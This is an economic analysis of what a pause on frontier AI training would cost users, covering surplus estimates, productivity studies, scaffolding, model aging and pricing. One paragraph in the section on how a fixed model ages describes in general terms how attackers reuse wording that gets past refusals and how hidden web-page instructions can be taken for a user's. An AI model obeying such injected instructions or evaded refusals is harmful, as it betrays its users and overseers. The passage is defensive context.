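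So a trap probably exists for some uses of AI in education. The study does not show one for AI in general, since a parent who wants AI out of schools may be happy to use it at work. Public unease is also weak evidence of a general trap. The Next Web (2026) reported a Pew survey in which 49 percent of American adults used chatbots and roughly two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly. Those answers could reflect a trap, but people can also be glad chatbots exist while worrying about privacy or jobs.

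The social media researchers also asked about product releases, which is closer to the question of a pause. Among iPhone owners, 91 percent said they would prefer that new models come out every other year rather than every year. The question was hypothetical, the survey was small, and a new phone costs far more than switching to a new chatbot. Still, people may buy an upgrade partly to keep up with others, in which case they would lose less if it came later for everyone.

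If the designer values her chatbot partly because rival designers use theirs to write proposals faster, a ban covering all designers would cost her less than the $30 a month she would want to give hers up alone. But she would still lose the help with her taxes, which is worth the same to her whatever her rivals use.

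## What each new generation of models adds for users

A training pause would leave people with most of the $172 billion a year that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate existing AI is worth to American users. They would miss the incremental surplus of later models. For one person and one new model:

Incremental surplus = (value of the new model − its price) − (value of the best existing option − its price)

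If a new model would give a user less surplus than the best existing option, its incremental surplus is zero. That option may come from another company, so a developer that only catches up with a rival gives consumers very little, even if its new model is much better than its last one. For someone who does not use AI, the best existing option is to go without, so the first model good enough to persuade them to use it adds its full surplus.

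The economist Jason Furman points out, in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026), that the usual monthly subscription has stayed at $20 for three years while the products have improved substantially. For people who kept paying $20, the full value of the improvement was added consumer surplus. Most available estimates put the value of a year of progress well below that of AI as a whole.

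### The growth in surplus since July 2025

The estimated total rose by $56 billion between July 2025 and March 2026. The online tracker run by Brynjolfsson and colleagues splits such a change into growth in users, growth in valuations and an interaction, which is the extra amount that new users add because valuations have risen too. Their figures give this split:

| Source of growth | Calculation | Billions of dollars a year |
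|---|---|---|
| More users at the old valuation | 16.55 million × $98 × 12 | 19.5 |
| Higher valuations for the old number of users | 98.78 million × $26.50 × 12 | 31.4 |
| Interaction | 16.55 million × $26.50 × 12 | 5.3 |

Higher valuations and the interaction come to about $37 billion, which may not all be the value of eight months of better models. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the growth unsurprising given how much models improved, but their surveys did not test whether better models caused it. People also learn to use the tools they have. The designer might have asked her chatbot only about deductions in July 2025 and been giving it client contracts to check by March 2026. Even an unchanged model would then have become more valuable to her, and a pause would not stop this kind of learning.

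Some of the $19 billion from additional users also reflects better models, since some of these users presumably joined because the models had become good enough. If newcomers value AI less than early adopters do, they also lower the average value per user, which hides part of the gain to existing users.

The $37 billion estimate may be too high. If the 2025 survey stopped at $400, as Collis's slides suggest, the comparable average for 2026 is about $106, and the same calculation gives $11 billion. The median, which does not depend on the cap, rose by about $8 a month over the same period, though the reason is unclear. In a small survey of 502 people in December 2024, the median was only $0.52.

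Average valuations then fell slightly between March and July 2026, according to the tracker, even though Anthropic launched a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, in June. The fall may be due to chance, because an average estimated from about 2,000 yes-or-no answers can easily be off by several dollars. Newer users may also have been less enthusiastic than earlier ones. Season may matter too, since students and office workers probably need AI less in July than in March. If so, part of the earlier rise from July to March was also seasonal.

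Few people had spent much time with Fable 5 by July, because the export-control order had kept it off the market for most of June. Average users may also have had little use for what the new models did better. The surveys can't separate these explanations, but the fall is a reason not to assume that every release makes AI more valuable to the average user.

### Blind comparisons of old and new models

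A more direct estimate comes from LMArena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Voters learn the models' names only after voting, so a new model's reputation should not affect their choice. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used about 85,000 of these comparisons to estimate how much people liked each model's answers, then calculated what all the models on the market were worth to an average user in July 2024 and July 2025.

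Consumer surplus per user rose by 38 percent over the year if people picked the best model for each request, and by 54 percent if they used one company's models for everything. Caoui converts these percentages into $37 to $53 a month by applying them to an average value of $98, which Caoui takes to be a figure for 2024. But the $98 probably comes from the July 2025 survey, at the end of the period. In that case the gain was smaller:

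- with a 38 percent rise, $98 − ($98 ÷ 1.38) = $27 a month
- with a 54 percent rise, $98 − ($98 ÷ 1.54) = $34 a month

Even the lower figure is more than a quarter of what AI was worth to the average user at the end of that year. By these estimates, a year's pause would be a large loss for users, although not all of the gain required a more intelligent model. Caoui attributes 61 percent of it to intelligence, measured by benchmark scores, reasoning ability and the amount of text a model can handle at once. The rest came from tone, readability and formatting. Intelligence accounted for 71 percent of the gain in coding but a little over half in practical guidance.

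Developers largely set a model's tone and formatting in post-training, so a pause on only the largest training runs could still allow much of the improvement that people notice in everyday advice. Some gains in intelligence may not help them anyway. Other things equal, models with higher coding scores gave less appealing answers to at least half of the requests involving writing, casual conversation or looking things up.

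LMArena is an imperfect guide to what consumers value. Its visitors probably enjoy comparing models more than most people do, and they can prefer a wrong answer. Most of their conversations consist of a single request and reply, so the votes provide little evidence about whether a newer model is better at tasks that take hours.

### How much time a newer model saves at work

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested newer and older models with people doing paid work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks typical of their professions, such as interpreting a statistical test or evaluating a supplier's contract. Each was randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of 13 models. Random assignment matters because otherwise the most capable workers may be the ones who seek out the newest models. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average and paid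 $15, with another $15 if an expert rated the work at least 5 out of 7.

Compared with working without AI, access to any of the models raised base pay per minute by 81 percent and the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9. Merali compared the models by release date and found that each year of progress reduced the time a task took by about 8 percent, or two minutes on a 25-minute task.

The gain looks larger when measured in pay. A year of progress added about $14 an hour to base earnings, compared with about $34 for having any model at all. However, the analysis by release date treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Some of the apparent yearly gain may therefore come from having AI at all rather than from having a newer model.

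Many pause proposals limit training compute, so it matters how much of the improvement came from compute. Merali attributes 56 percent to compute and 44 percent to better algorithms. The calculation uses an estimate that ten times as much training compute reduces task time by about 6 percent. Compute grew roughly sixfold a year over the period, which accounts for 4.8 percentage points of the 8.3-point yearly improvement. Merali attributes the remaining 3.5 points to algorithms.

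This split is uncertain because the estimated effect of compute was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Newer models also tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so comparing models by compute alone probably attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. If the split were right, a limit on compute that let algorithms keep improving would have preserved a little under half of the time savings. An all-inference pause would have preserved much less, since companies could not have trained new models with the better algorithms.

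Newer models helped less with agentic tasks, which involve several steps and outside tools, such as building a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Task time fell by 10.7 percent a year on analysis and writing but by 4.8 percent on agentic tasks, a decline that Merali could not distinguish from zero.

When Merali had the models do the analysis and writing tasks alone, those with more training compute did better, and the best scored above 6 out of 7 for quality. People without AI averaged 3.5. Surprisingly, people working with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, because they improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. If people behave this way outside the experiment, much of the benefit of an upgrade would not show up in the finished work, and users could get more out of existing models during a pause by learning when to leave a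 good answer alone.

An earlier experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), found larger gains from compute. In it, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or without AI. A tenfold increase in training compute made them 12.3 percent faster and, unlike in the later study, also improved their grades. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators, so a newer model may help most when people are weak at the task.

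The 8 percent figure may be too low for the models of 2026. Participants in the 2025 experiment did short tasks in a plain chat window without tools. Current models can search, run programs and work for hours on a single assignment, so the experiment gave little indication of what progress in those areas is worth. But a stronger model does not by itself stop people from spoiling good drafts, and longer assignments may give them more opportunities to do so.

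### What people do when a new model comes out

Business customers often move to new models quickly. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines use through Microsoft's Azure cloud service and OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. By December 2025, the ten most popular models on OpenRouter handled about 60 percent of its traffic, and all ten had been released since early February. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose.

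This turnover shows that upgrades are worth something to developers, but not that they are worth a lot. Changing models on OpenRouter takes so little effort that even a small improvement at the same price is a good reason to switch.

Most customers also chose models well below the frontier. Demirer and colleagues rated models with an index combining eight benchmarks. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but models scoring roughly 0.6 or less processed about 90 percent of the text. The average score of the models used was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. The researchers infer that for many uses, the extra intelligence of the best models does not justify their higher prices.

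People who use cheap models could still lose from a pause. The index score of the median model in use, weighted by the amount of text, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025 as people adopted newer models. Abilities first available only in expensive models have tended to reach cheap ones later. Someone who always uses a cheap model might therefore notice nothing in the first months of a pause, and miss out on improvements only after cheap models had caught up with the frontier.

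Some customers stay with an old model even when a better one costs about the same. Claude 4 Sonnet came out at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7, but demand for the older model remained substantial. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* suggests that testing a replacement may be expensive, that developers may have built their products around one model, or that models may differ in ways people care about. Consumers can also become attached to a model. Caoui notes that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after releasing the more intelligent GPT-5 because people still preferred the older model's style. Those users gained little or nothing from the release, and some would have been happier keeping GPT-4o throughout and never getting GPT-5.

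OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, and almost half of recent use was for programming. The card payments that Egan and colleagues examined are more informative about consumers. Subscribers switched between companies more often around major releases, so some care enough about a new model to change services. But nearly all paying users have plans that cost $30 a month or less, which suggests that few consumers think the most generous access to the best models is worth the extra money.

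Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, cautions that card records do not show why a person chose a service and leave out free users and company accounts. A spike in switching could partly reflect advertising or curiosity. Free users may be even less interested in frontier models, or they may gain the most when a company puts a better model into its free version.

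The attorney Jonathan Gropper, quoted in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026), says advanced users keep several subscriptions and use each service for what it does best. Egan and colleagues found that keeping several subscriptions was common but had declined as the services became more capable. A person who already pays for two services gains less from an upgrade to either, because the other can do much of the same work.

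### Tasks that older models could not do

An average improvement of a few percent can greatly increase what people can delegate to a model. Suppose the designer's accountant charges $600 for a tax return. A model that gets nine-tenths of the return right saves her very little, since she still needs the accountant to find the mistakes. A slightly better model that she can trust with the whole return saves her the $600.

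Abilities can improve abruptly. When the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a reasoning test, in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzles, while the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard setup. Nobody could have predicted this improvement from a trend of 8 percent a year. A training pause that began in March would probably have prevented most of it.

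Progress on practical work has been less complete than progress on puzzles. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center.

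An employer who wants to hand over entire research projects is therefore in the same position as the designer whose return is nine-tenths right. Much of the benefit would come from the remaining improvement, which a pause starting now would postpone. How much users would lose from a pause depends partly on which of these thresholds models were about to cross, and we can't tell that from estimates based on past averages.

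Most casual users would lose less from a pause, since the models they already have are probably good enough for recipes, spelling and simple questions. If a newer model made every task 8 percent faster, someone who used AI for an hour a month would save about five minutes, while a programmer who used it for 100 hours a month would save eight hours. Programming was also among the uses for which OpenRouter's customers adopted new models fastest. Since a minority of users account for most of the measured surplus, the total cost of a pause would depend heavily on people like the programmer.

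The designer is somewhere in between. In most years, a pause might cost her the $8 a month that a better chatbot is worth to her. In the year when a model would first have been able to do her whole tax return, the pause would also cost her the $600 she pays her accountant.

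## How a model improves and ages without new frontier training

The designer's chatbot could become more useful to her during a pause even if nobody trained a better model. Its developer could let it read her receipts, connect it to the current tax rules or give it more time to check its work, and she could reorganize her bookkeeping around it. She would be better off than she is today, but most of these improvements would also have come without a pause. They reduce what she loses from the pause only if companies work harder on them when they can't train new models, or if a new model would have made them unnecessary.

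### Better software around the same model

Scaffolding, which many developers call a harness, determines which documents a model sees, which tools it can use, what it keeps from earlier steps and whether anything checks the result. With suitable scaffolding, and no change to the numbers inside the model, the designer's chatbot could open a folder of receipts, enter the totals in a spreadsheet and go back to any receipt that did not match her bank statement.

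The effect can be large. On ARC-AGI-3, which places a model in simple games without telling it the rules or the goal, the adapted setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score from 70.3 to 100 percent. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Argon went from 49.8 to 97.5 percent with its own adapter.

The adapters mostly help with memory. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, this raised the best score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra from 62.7 to 99.9 percent. In games the model solved on both setups, it used about half as many word fragments with the adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*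 (2026) reports that the same two changes had already tripled the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results are weaker evidence about a pause than they seem. OpenAI offered both features to developers, so customers who used them already had the better performance. Scaffolding also can't do much for a model that lacks the underlying ability. The best models of March 2026 scored under 1 percent on the test, and tripling that score would have left them under 3 percent.

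Once a model has adequate scaffolding, further changes to it seem to add little, at least in programming. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models with three widely used coding scaffolds on real software repairs. They also repeated many runs unchanged, because a model's score varies between attempts. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed 13 percent of the outcomes, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a gap of more than 5 points between scaffolds in eight of twelve comparisons. One scaffold gave the model a single tool and no help with long conversations, yet on average it did about as well as Claude Code, a full commercial product.

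The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the hardest tasks whichever scaffold it used, while a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 10 to 15. Liu and Han also cite a study in which 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold did not significantly improve a fixed model's performance and nearly doubled the text it processed.

Bad combinations of model and scaffold are still worth fixing. One scaffold trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it did not continue answers that had reached a length limit. Similar problems may explain part of the larger gaps in other tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on a coding test with a standardized scaffold and 55.4 percent with Claude Code.

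*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 54 benchmarks, the range of scores between models was 5.2 times the range between scaffolds. The eight models tested included some cheap, weak ones, so the ratio would probably be smaller for someone choosing between this year's best model and last year's. Even so, programmers may have little to gain from better scaffolding during a pause, and they are among those who would lose most from going without new models. People whose software doesn't yet retain information from one day to the next could gain more from it.

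Scaffolding looked more promising as a substitute for training in 2023 than it does now. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated that most of the improvements they reviewed raised performance on the relevant tests more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Developers have since trained some of those techniques, including step-by-step reasoning, into the models, so applying them during a pause could not produce the same gains again.

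### More inference, current documents and small updates

A model can also do better by using more computation on each question. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort, 54.8 percent at high effort and 62.7 percent at the maximum. However, it scored 35.2 percent with reasoning switched off, which is higher than at low effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting, so effort made little difference.

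More reasoning can make a task cheaper. On the standard setup, the run at maximum effort cost about $26,000, compared with $38,000 at low effort, perhaps because the model wasted fewer moves. On an easy question, though, the extra computation would mostly be wasted.

Engineers can also make old models cheaper to run. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, compressed an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters to run on a single workstation graphics card without internet access. The system scored 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard without any training on the test games. It tested guesses about each game's rules and saved what it learned in files. But Frieder also used reinforcement learning on one of the selected entries and trained the compressed model to recover lost quality, so a strict pause might have prevented part of this work.

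Access to documents makes a model more accurate as well as more current. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026), testimony to a Senate committee, describes a randomized trial in which 137 law students completed six realistic legal tasks. A system that looked up legal sources produced fewer invented citations, while an early reasoning model improved the depth of the students' analysis. The tools raised productivity by 50 to 130 percent on five of the six tasks. A developer could give an old model a legal library during a pause, but the better reasoning came from training.

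Search can also introduce errors. Shi and colleagues found that Gemini models sometimes started with a correct answer and then replaced it with conflicting information from the web.

Small changes to a model's weights can repair a fault, but they may add very little ability. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment on a tiny open-weight model. On 93 percent of a set of math problems, the model repeated itself until it ran out of space. GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016 percent of the model's weights, which raised the model's score from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. But the unedited model already scored 44 to 52 percent with its long reasoning mode off. Similar edits to another tiny model, which rarely repeated itself, raised its score from 6.8 to at most 7.7 percent.

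Ordinary fine-tuning can do more than this, especially for a specialized job, but it may make a model less flexible. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned to work with one scaffold scored as many as 29 points lower with another.

A strict pause could restrict several of these methods, since some proposals cover fine-tuning and research on better ways to run old models. Better instructions, access to documents and most product design would probably stay legal. But regulators who wanted to limit what models can do, not just how companies train them, might see a 37-point gain from scaffolding as a loophole.

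### Changing the product and the work around it

Product design can change what people get from a model. The Turkish experiment in which students did worse in mathematics after losing unrestricted access to AI also tested a version designed as a tutor. According to Rinehart, the tutor helped students about as much during practice as the unrestricted version and largely avoided the later decline. Another study, of 18,904 students, tested an AI tutor that responded only after a student had submitted an answer. Students with the tutor completed 36 percent more math problems and got a slightly larger share of them right.

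Teaching people to use a model helps as well. Consultants who received a short introduction to GPT-4 did better than those who received only the model. Yet only 36 percent of workers in a survey by the consulting firm BCG felt properly trained to use AI, according to Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*

The largest improvements may require firms to reorganize, which is harder. Rinehart reports that in an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 firms, people who used an AI tool spent 31 percent less time on email but about the same amount of time in meetings. Workers can change how they handle their own email, but canceling a weekly meeting requires other people to agree.

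Other parts of a job can also limit the gain. Imas gives the example of a software developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for colleagues to review it. If writing code takes 10 hours of a 40-hour week, doubling the speed saves only five hours. To save more, the firm has to change how it reviews code, and it can do that without a new model.

Electricity took decades to transform factories for this reason. American manufacturers began adopting it in the 1890s, but it did not overtake steam until around 1920, and the transition lasted into the 1940s. Old factories had a large central engine that drove the machines through belts. The biggest gains from electric power came only after manufacturers redesigned their buildings and learned to organize production differently.

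Economists call one consequence of such delays the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and then rises above where it began, roughly tracing a J. Suppose an accounting firm moves five of its 100 employees from client work to redesigning its procedures. The firm does 5 percent less for clients while paying for the same hours, so its measured productivity falls by 5 percent. If the new procedures later let all 100 employees do 15 percent more, productivity rises above its original level.

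Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, reports Brynjolfsson's estimate that firms are likely to invest $9 or $10 in intangibles, such as learning and new procedures, for every dollar they invest in tangible technology. If firms have already made many of these investments in AI, some of the benefits could arrive during a pause. But until later results come in, a firm at the bottom of the curve looks much like one that has wasted its money.

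### How much value is still unused

Many businesses still use AI lightly or not at all. A quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 (*Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Gallup found that 16 percent of US employees used it daily at work in the third quarter (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit.

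Estimates of AI adoption vary widely because surveys cover different firms and use different questions. Wells describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries in which just under 70 percent of firms used AI, but 89 percent reported no effect on productivity.

Supporters of a pause can argue from such figures that existing models hold years of unused value. Firms that don't use AI could start, and those that use it badly could copy those that use it well. This is essentially the "AI summer" that the Future of Life Institute promised in 2023. If most of the benefit depends on training staff and reorganizing work, firms need to do those things more than they need better models.

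But low adoption may also mean that the models aren't good enough yet. Danish researchers studied 25,000 workers in occupations where AI should be useful. At firms that provided chatbots and training, 93 percent of workers had used AI at work and 19 percent saved more than an hour a day. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, AI had no detectable effect on workers' earnings or recorded hours, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. This could be because workers underused a valuable tool or because the tool wasn't worth much to their employers. The models in the study are now old, so the results are weak evidence about 2026 models.

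People also adopt a technology because it improves. Farmers in the American Wheat Belt started using tractors in the 1920s, but tractors took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt. Rinehart cites research by Daniel Gross, who found that early tractors suited only a narrow range of jobs and spread widely once manufacturers had made them more versatile. If engineers had stopped improving tractors in 1925, corn farmers would have gained little from another 20 years to get used to them.

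Both histories probably apply to AI, but to different users. A firm that could already automate its invoices but hasn't yet is like the factory owner who needed to move his machines. A firm that wants to hand whole research projects to AI is more like the corn farmer and would lose much more from a pause, since none of the six models Epoch AI tested met its standard for that work.

Fast progress may discourage some firms from adopting AI, because an expensive reorganization around today's model could be obsolete in a year. During a pause, these firms would have less reason to wait. Other firms, which invested because they expected better models, might cancel their plans. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, and the adoption surveys can't settle it because they all took place while models were improving quickly.

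Participants in an online forum disagreed about how far existing models could take the economy. One predicted that growth would still rise comfortably above 5 percent a year if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving at 2027 levels, largely because engineers would keep adapting it to robots. This commenter considered the remaining problems fairly ordinary, such as choosing which robots to mass-produce and training them for particular jobs, and expected robots to replace at least 10 percent of manual labor by 2030 even with a pause. The commenter also thought robot makers had reason to delay choosing designs while AI was improving quickly.

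The other participant was confident that robots would not replace that much labor by 2030, with or without a pause. The participant also pointed out that many pause proposals would limit the supply of AI chips, which robot developers need for training and for simulating practice. Robotics would still slow down, though less than chatbot development, because its main shortage is data.

The 5 percent prediction seems too high to rely on. Wells cites a 2025 estimate by Alexander Arnon of the University of Pennsylvania that AI would raise US productivity and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or roughly 0.15 percentage points a year. If growth would otherwise be about 2 percent, reaching 5 percent would take another 3 percentage points a year, 20 times Arnon's estimate. His estimate predates the models of 2026 and may well be too low, but the commenter offered no calculation to support one so much higher.

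### How a fixed model ages

The designer's chatbot will fall behind on tax law, but that is fairly easy to fix. Search can supply a new tax rate, and her developer can give the model the latest official guide whenever she asks about deductions.

Giving a model new documents to read works less well when a change affects nearly everything the model does. If a programming tool that developers use every day is completely redesigned, the model has to read the new manual before each job and may still write code the old way. A small update to the model would probably help more, and even MIRI's draft treaty would allow one. No one knows how an aging model would perform after many years of such updates, since ChatGPT came out only in late 2022.

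Some faults are easier to fix than others. Better scaffolding can fix answers that stop too early, and a new setting or a small edit to the weights may stop a model from repeating itself. Reasoning mistakes are harder to fix. Shi and colleagues analyzed 6,028 failed attempts by three frontier models on hard tasks. Wrong facts, faulty algorithms and code that failed hidden tests were the most common problems, whichever scaffold the models used. Search might correct some of the facts, but the other errors suggest that the models lack abilities that small updates would be unlikely to add.

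Attackers learn while the model stays the same. Someone who finds wording that gets past a model's refusals can reuse and share it, and it may work on every copy. With an open-weight model, attackers can practice privately for as long as they like. A model that searches the web may also mistake instructions hidden in a page for its user's.

Developers can respond to jailbreaks without retraining the model by filtering requests, closing accounts or limiting which tools it can use. A filter may stop a known trick but miss a reworded version, and a stricter filter will block more legitimate requests. Making the model itself harder to fool usually takes further training. A small update may be enough to stop a particular trick, but a broad improvement, such as the one OpenAI reported between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, may take much more training. A pause would also help defenders somewhat, because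 they could study the same model for years without a new release making their tests obsolete.

The likely remedies for these problems are as follows:

| Problem | Search or outside software | Small update | Substantial retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new tax rate | Usually enough | Rarely needed | Not needed |
| A redesigned programming tool | Helps with short jobs | Probably enough | Perhaps for expert work |
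| Repeated or cut-off answers | Often enough | Can fix some cases | Rarely needed |
| Poor reasoning on long tasks | Helps somewhat | Helps a little | Probably needed |
| A known way around refusals | Filters catch some attempts | May be enough | Needed for broad resistance |

Open-weight models are harder to maintain because their developers can't update copies that people have downloaded. If the designer ran one on her own computer, she would have to install each update herself. Under a pause that banned all updates, she could still give the model new tax guides, but any weakness in the model itself would remain.

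## Whether existing systems would stay available at today's prices

A company allowed to keep running a model during a pause could still withdraw it, end its free version or raise its price. The company whose model the designer uses could raise her subscription from $20 to $30 or halve the number of questions she may ask each day. Either change would leave her worse off than today, even though the model was still allowed. But a pause would also free chips that now train models, and a developer with nothing new to sell might have to compete on price.

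During a pause of a year or two, prices seem more likely to fall than rise for paying users. Free users face more risk, as does anyone attached to one particular model.

### Chips that would no longer train models

Leading developers use much of their compute for purposes other than serving customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after putting more than half into research in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Using Anthropic's October IPO filing, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) calculates that at most 38 percent of the company's compute spending went to serving paying customers in 2025, and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, internal use and free users.

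If OpenAI used all its chips for inference, it could run about twice as much inference as it does now. Anthropic could run up to 3.7 times as much for paying customers, or less if free users already take up much of the rest of its chips.

Only a pause that moved all compute to inference would free that much. A pause on large training runs would free far less, because developers use most of their research compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* shows this pattern at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and Epoch AI also found it at OpenAI in 2024. For a company that divides its compute evenly between research and inference, stopping only the final runs would free less than a quarter of the total, enough to raise inference by less than half. The company might also use the freed chips for more experiments instead.

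Customers would probably use whatever capacity developers offered them. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. According to Gan, Anthropic says that demand has historically exceeded its capacity and that it treats its compute as "a single, fungible pool." But Anthropic also warns investors that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, and customers wouldn't benefit from chips they couldn't use.

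The effect on price depends on how much more people buy when AI gets cheaper. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent price cut raises use by slightly more than 1 percent in the short run. If use rose by exactly 1 percent, total spending would stay the same, so selling twice as much inference would require roughly halving the price. The real fall might be larger, because their estimate comes from software developers choosing between companies that host the same model, and changing hosts is easier than thinking of new uses for AI.

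The designer might not see this in her bill, since the usual subscription has stayed at $20 for three years. Higher usage limits are more likely, and she might also have to wait behind larger customers. Sacra, an investor research site, reports that about 11,900 customers brought in 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September. Some 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest, or about $230 each.

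After the first few months, new chips would matter more than reassigned ones. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled in one quarter to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At that rate, Broadcom would take about nine months to ship as much computing power as the five largest American AI developers together were using at the end of 2025. Newer chips are also especially good at inference. The capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, compared with 2.6 for compute as a whole, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

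Developers might order fewer chips during a pause, but they have already signed contracts for years of supply. A moratorium on data centers, such as the one Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March, would be much worse for prices than a limit on training.

### Why a given level of ability gets cheaper

Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about 1,000-fold by late 2025. A job that once cost $10 would cost about a cent. Yet the average price customers paid per token barely changed, because they kept moving to better models. If they had no better models to move to, any further fall in prices would lower their bills more.

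How far prices would keep falling depends on why they have been falling, since a pause would stop some of the causes but not others.

One cause is that developers train small models to do what only large ones could do before. A model a tenth of the size needs about a tenth of the arithmetic for each word it writes. Epoch AI describes two ways to do this. In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a more capable one. In overtraining, the developer trains a small model for much longer than would make sense if training were the only expense. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, within limits, a developer who uses ten times the training compute can get the same performance with about a tenth of the inference compute.

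Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and $1 billion to run over its lifetime. By this estimate, spending $300 million on training would cut the running cost to about $333 million and the total from $1.1 billion to $633 million. A developer with many users therefore saves money by training more. An all-inference pause would prevent frontier companies from doing this. If only the largest runs were limited, they could still do it, and small models could gradually approach the level where the frontier had stopped.

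Newer chips and better serving software also reduce costs. Both kinds of improvement would continue under most kinds of pause, although MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research on inference methods and the design of more efficient chips.

Competition holds prices down most for open-weight models, because any company with the hardware can sell access to them. The number of companies doing so rose from 27 to 90 during 2025, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same models. At the same benchmark level, open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones. But they never reached 30 percent of use on OpenRouter, so customers evidently value something in closed models that benchmarks don't measure.

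Closed models have steadier prices, and cuts often come with a new release. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters to contractual discounts and price reductions "introduced as part of new model versions." That was about 3.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue. A pause would prevent the releases that usually bring these cuts, so someone who stayed with one closed model might wait a long time for a lower price.

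Competition from open-weight models could keep prices down instead. The best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January on Epoch AI's general index, and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If a pause stopped only models beyond the current frontier, open-weight developers could plausibly match most of today's closed models within a year. Closed developers would then struggle to charge ten times as much. Under PauseAI's or MIRI's much lower limits, nobody could legally train the competing models, so the gap would remain.

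| Source of lower prices | Pause only on models beyond today's frontier | Broad pause on general-purpose training |
|---|---|---|
| Small models that match older large ones | Continues | Mostly stops |
| Rivals catching up | Continues up to the frontier | Stops |
| Newer chips | Continues, perhaps with fewer orders | Continues unless the rules cover chips |
| Better serving software | Continues | Continues unless the rules cover this research |
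| More hosts for open-weight models | Continues | Continues for models already published |

### Whether serving users pays for itself

The accounts suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI both earn more from users than they spend on the compute to serve them, though their finances are otherwise very different. This matters because a company that lost money on every answer could keep today's prices only as long as investors were willing to cover its losses.

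| | Revenue | All compute | Compute for serving users | Serving cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | About $17 billion | About $8 billion | About 64 cents |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $2.7 billion | 60 cents |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | At most $2.4 billion, for paying customers | At most 15 cents |

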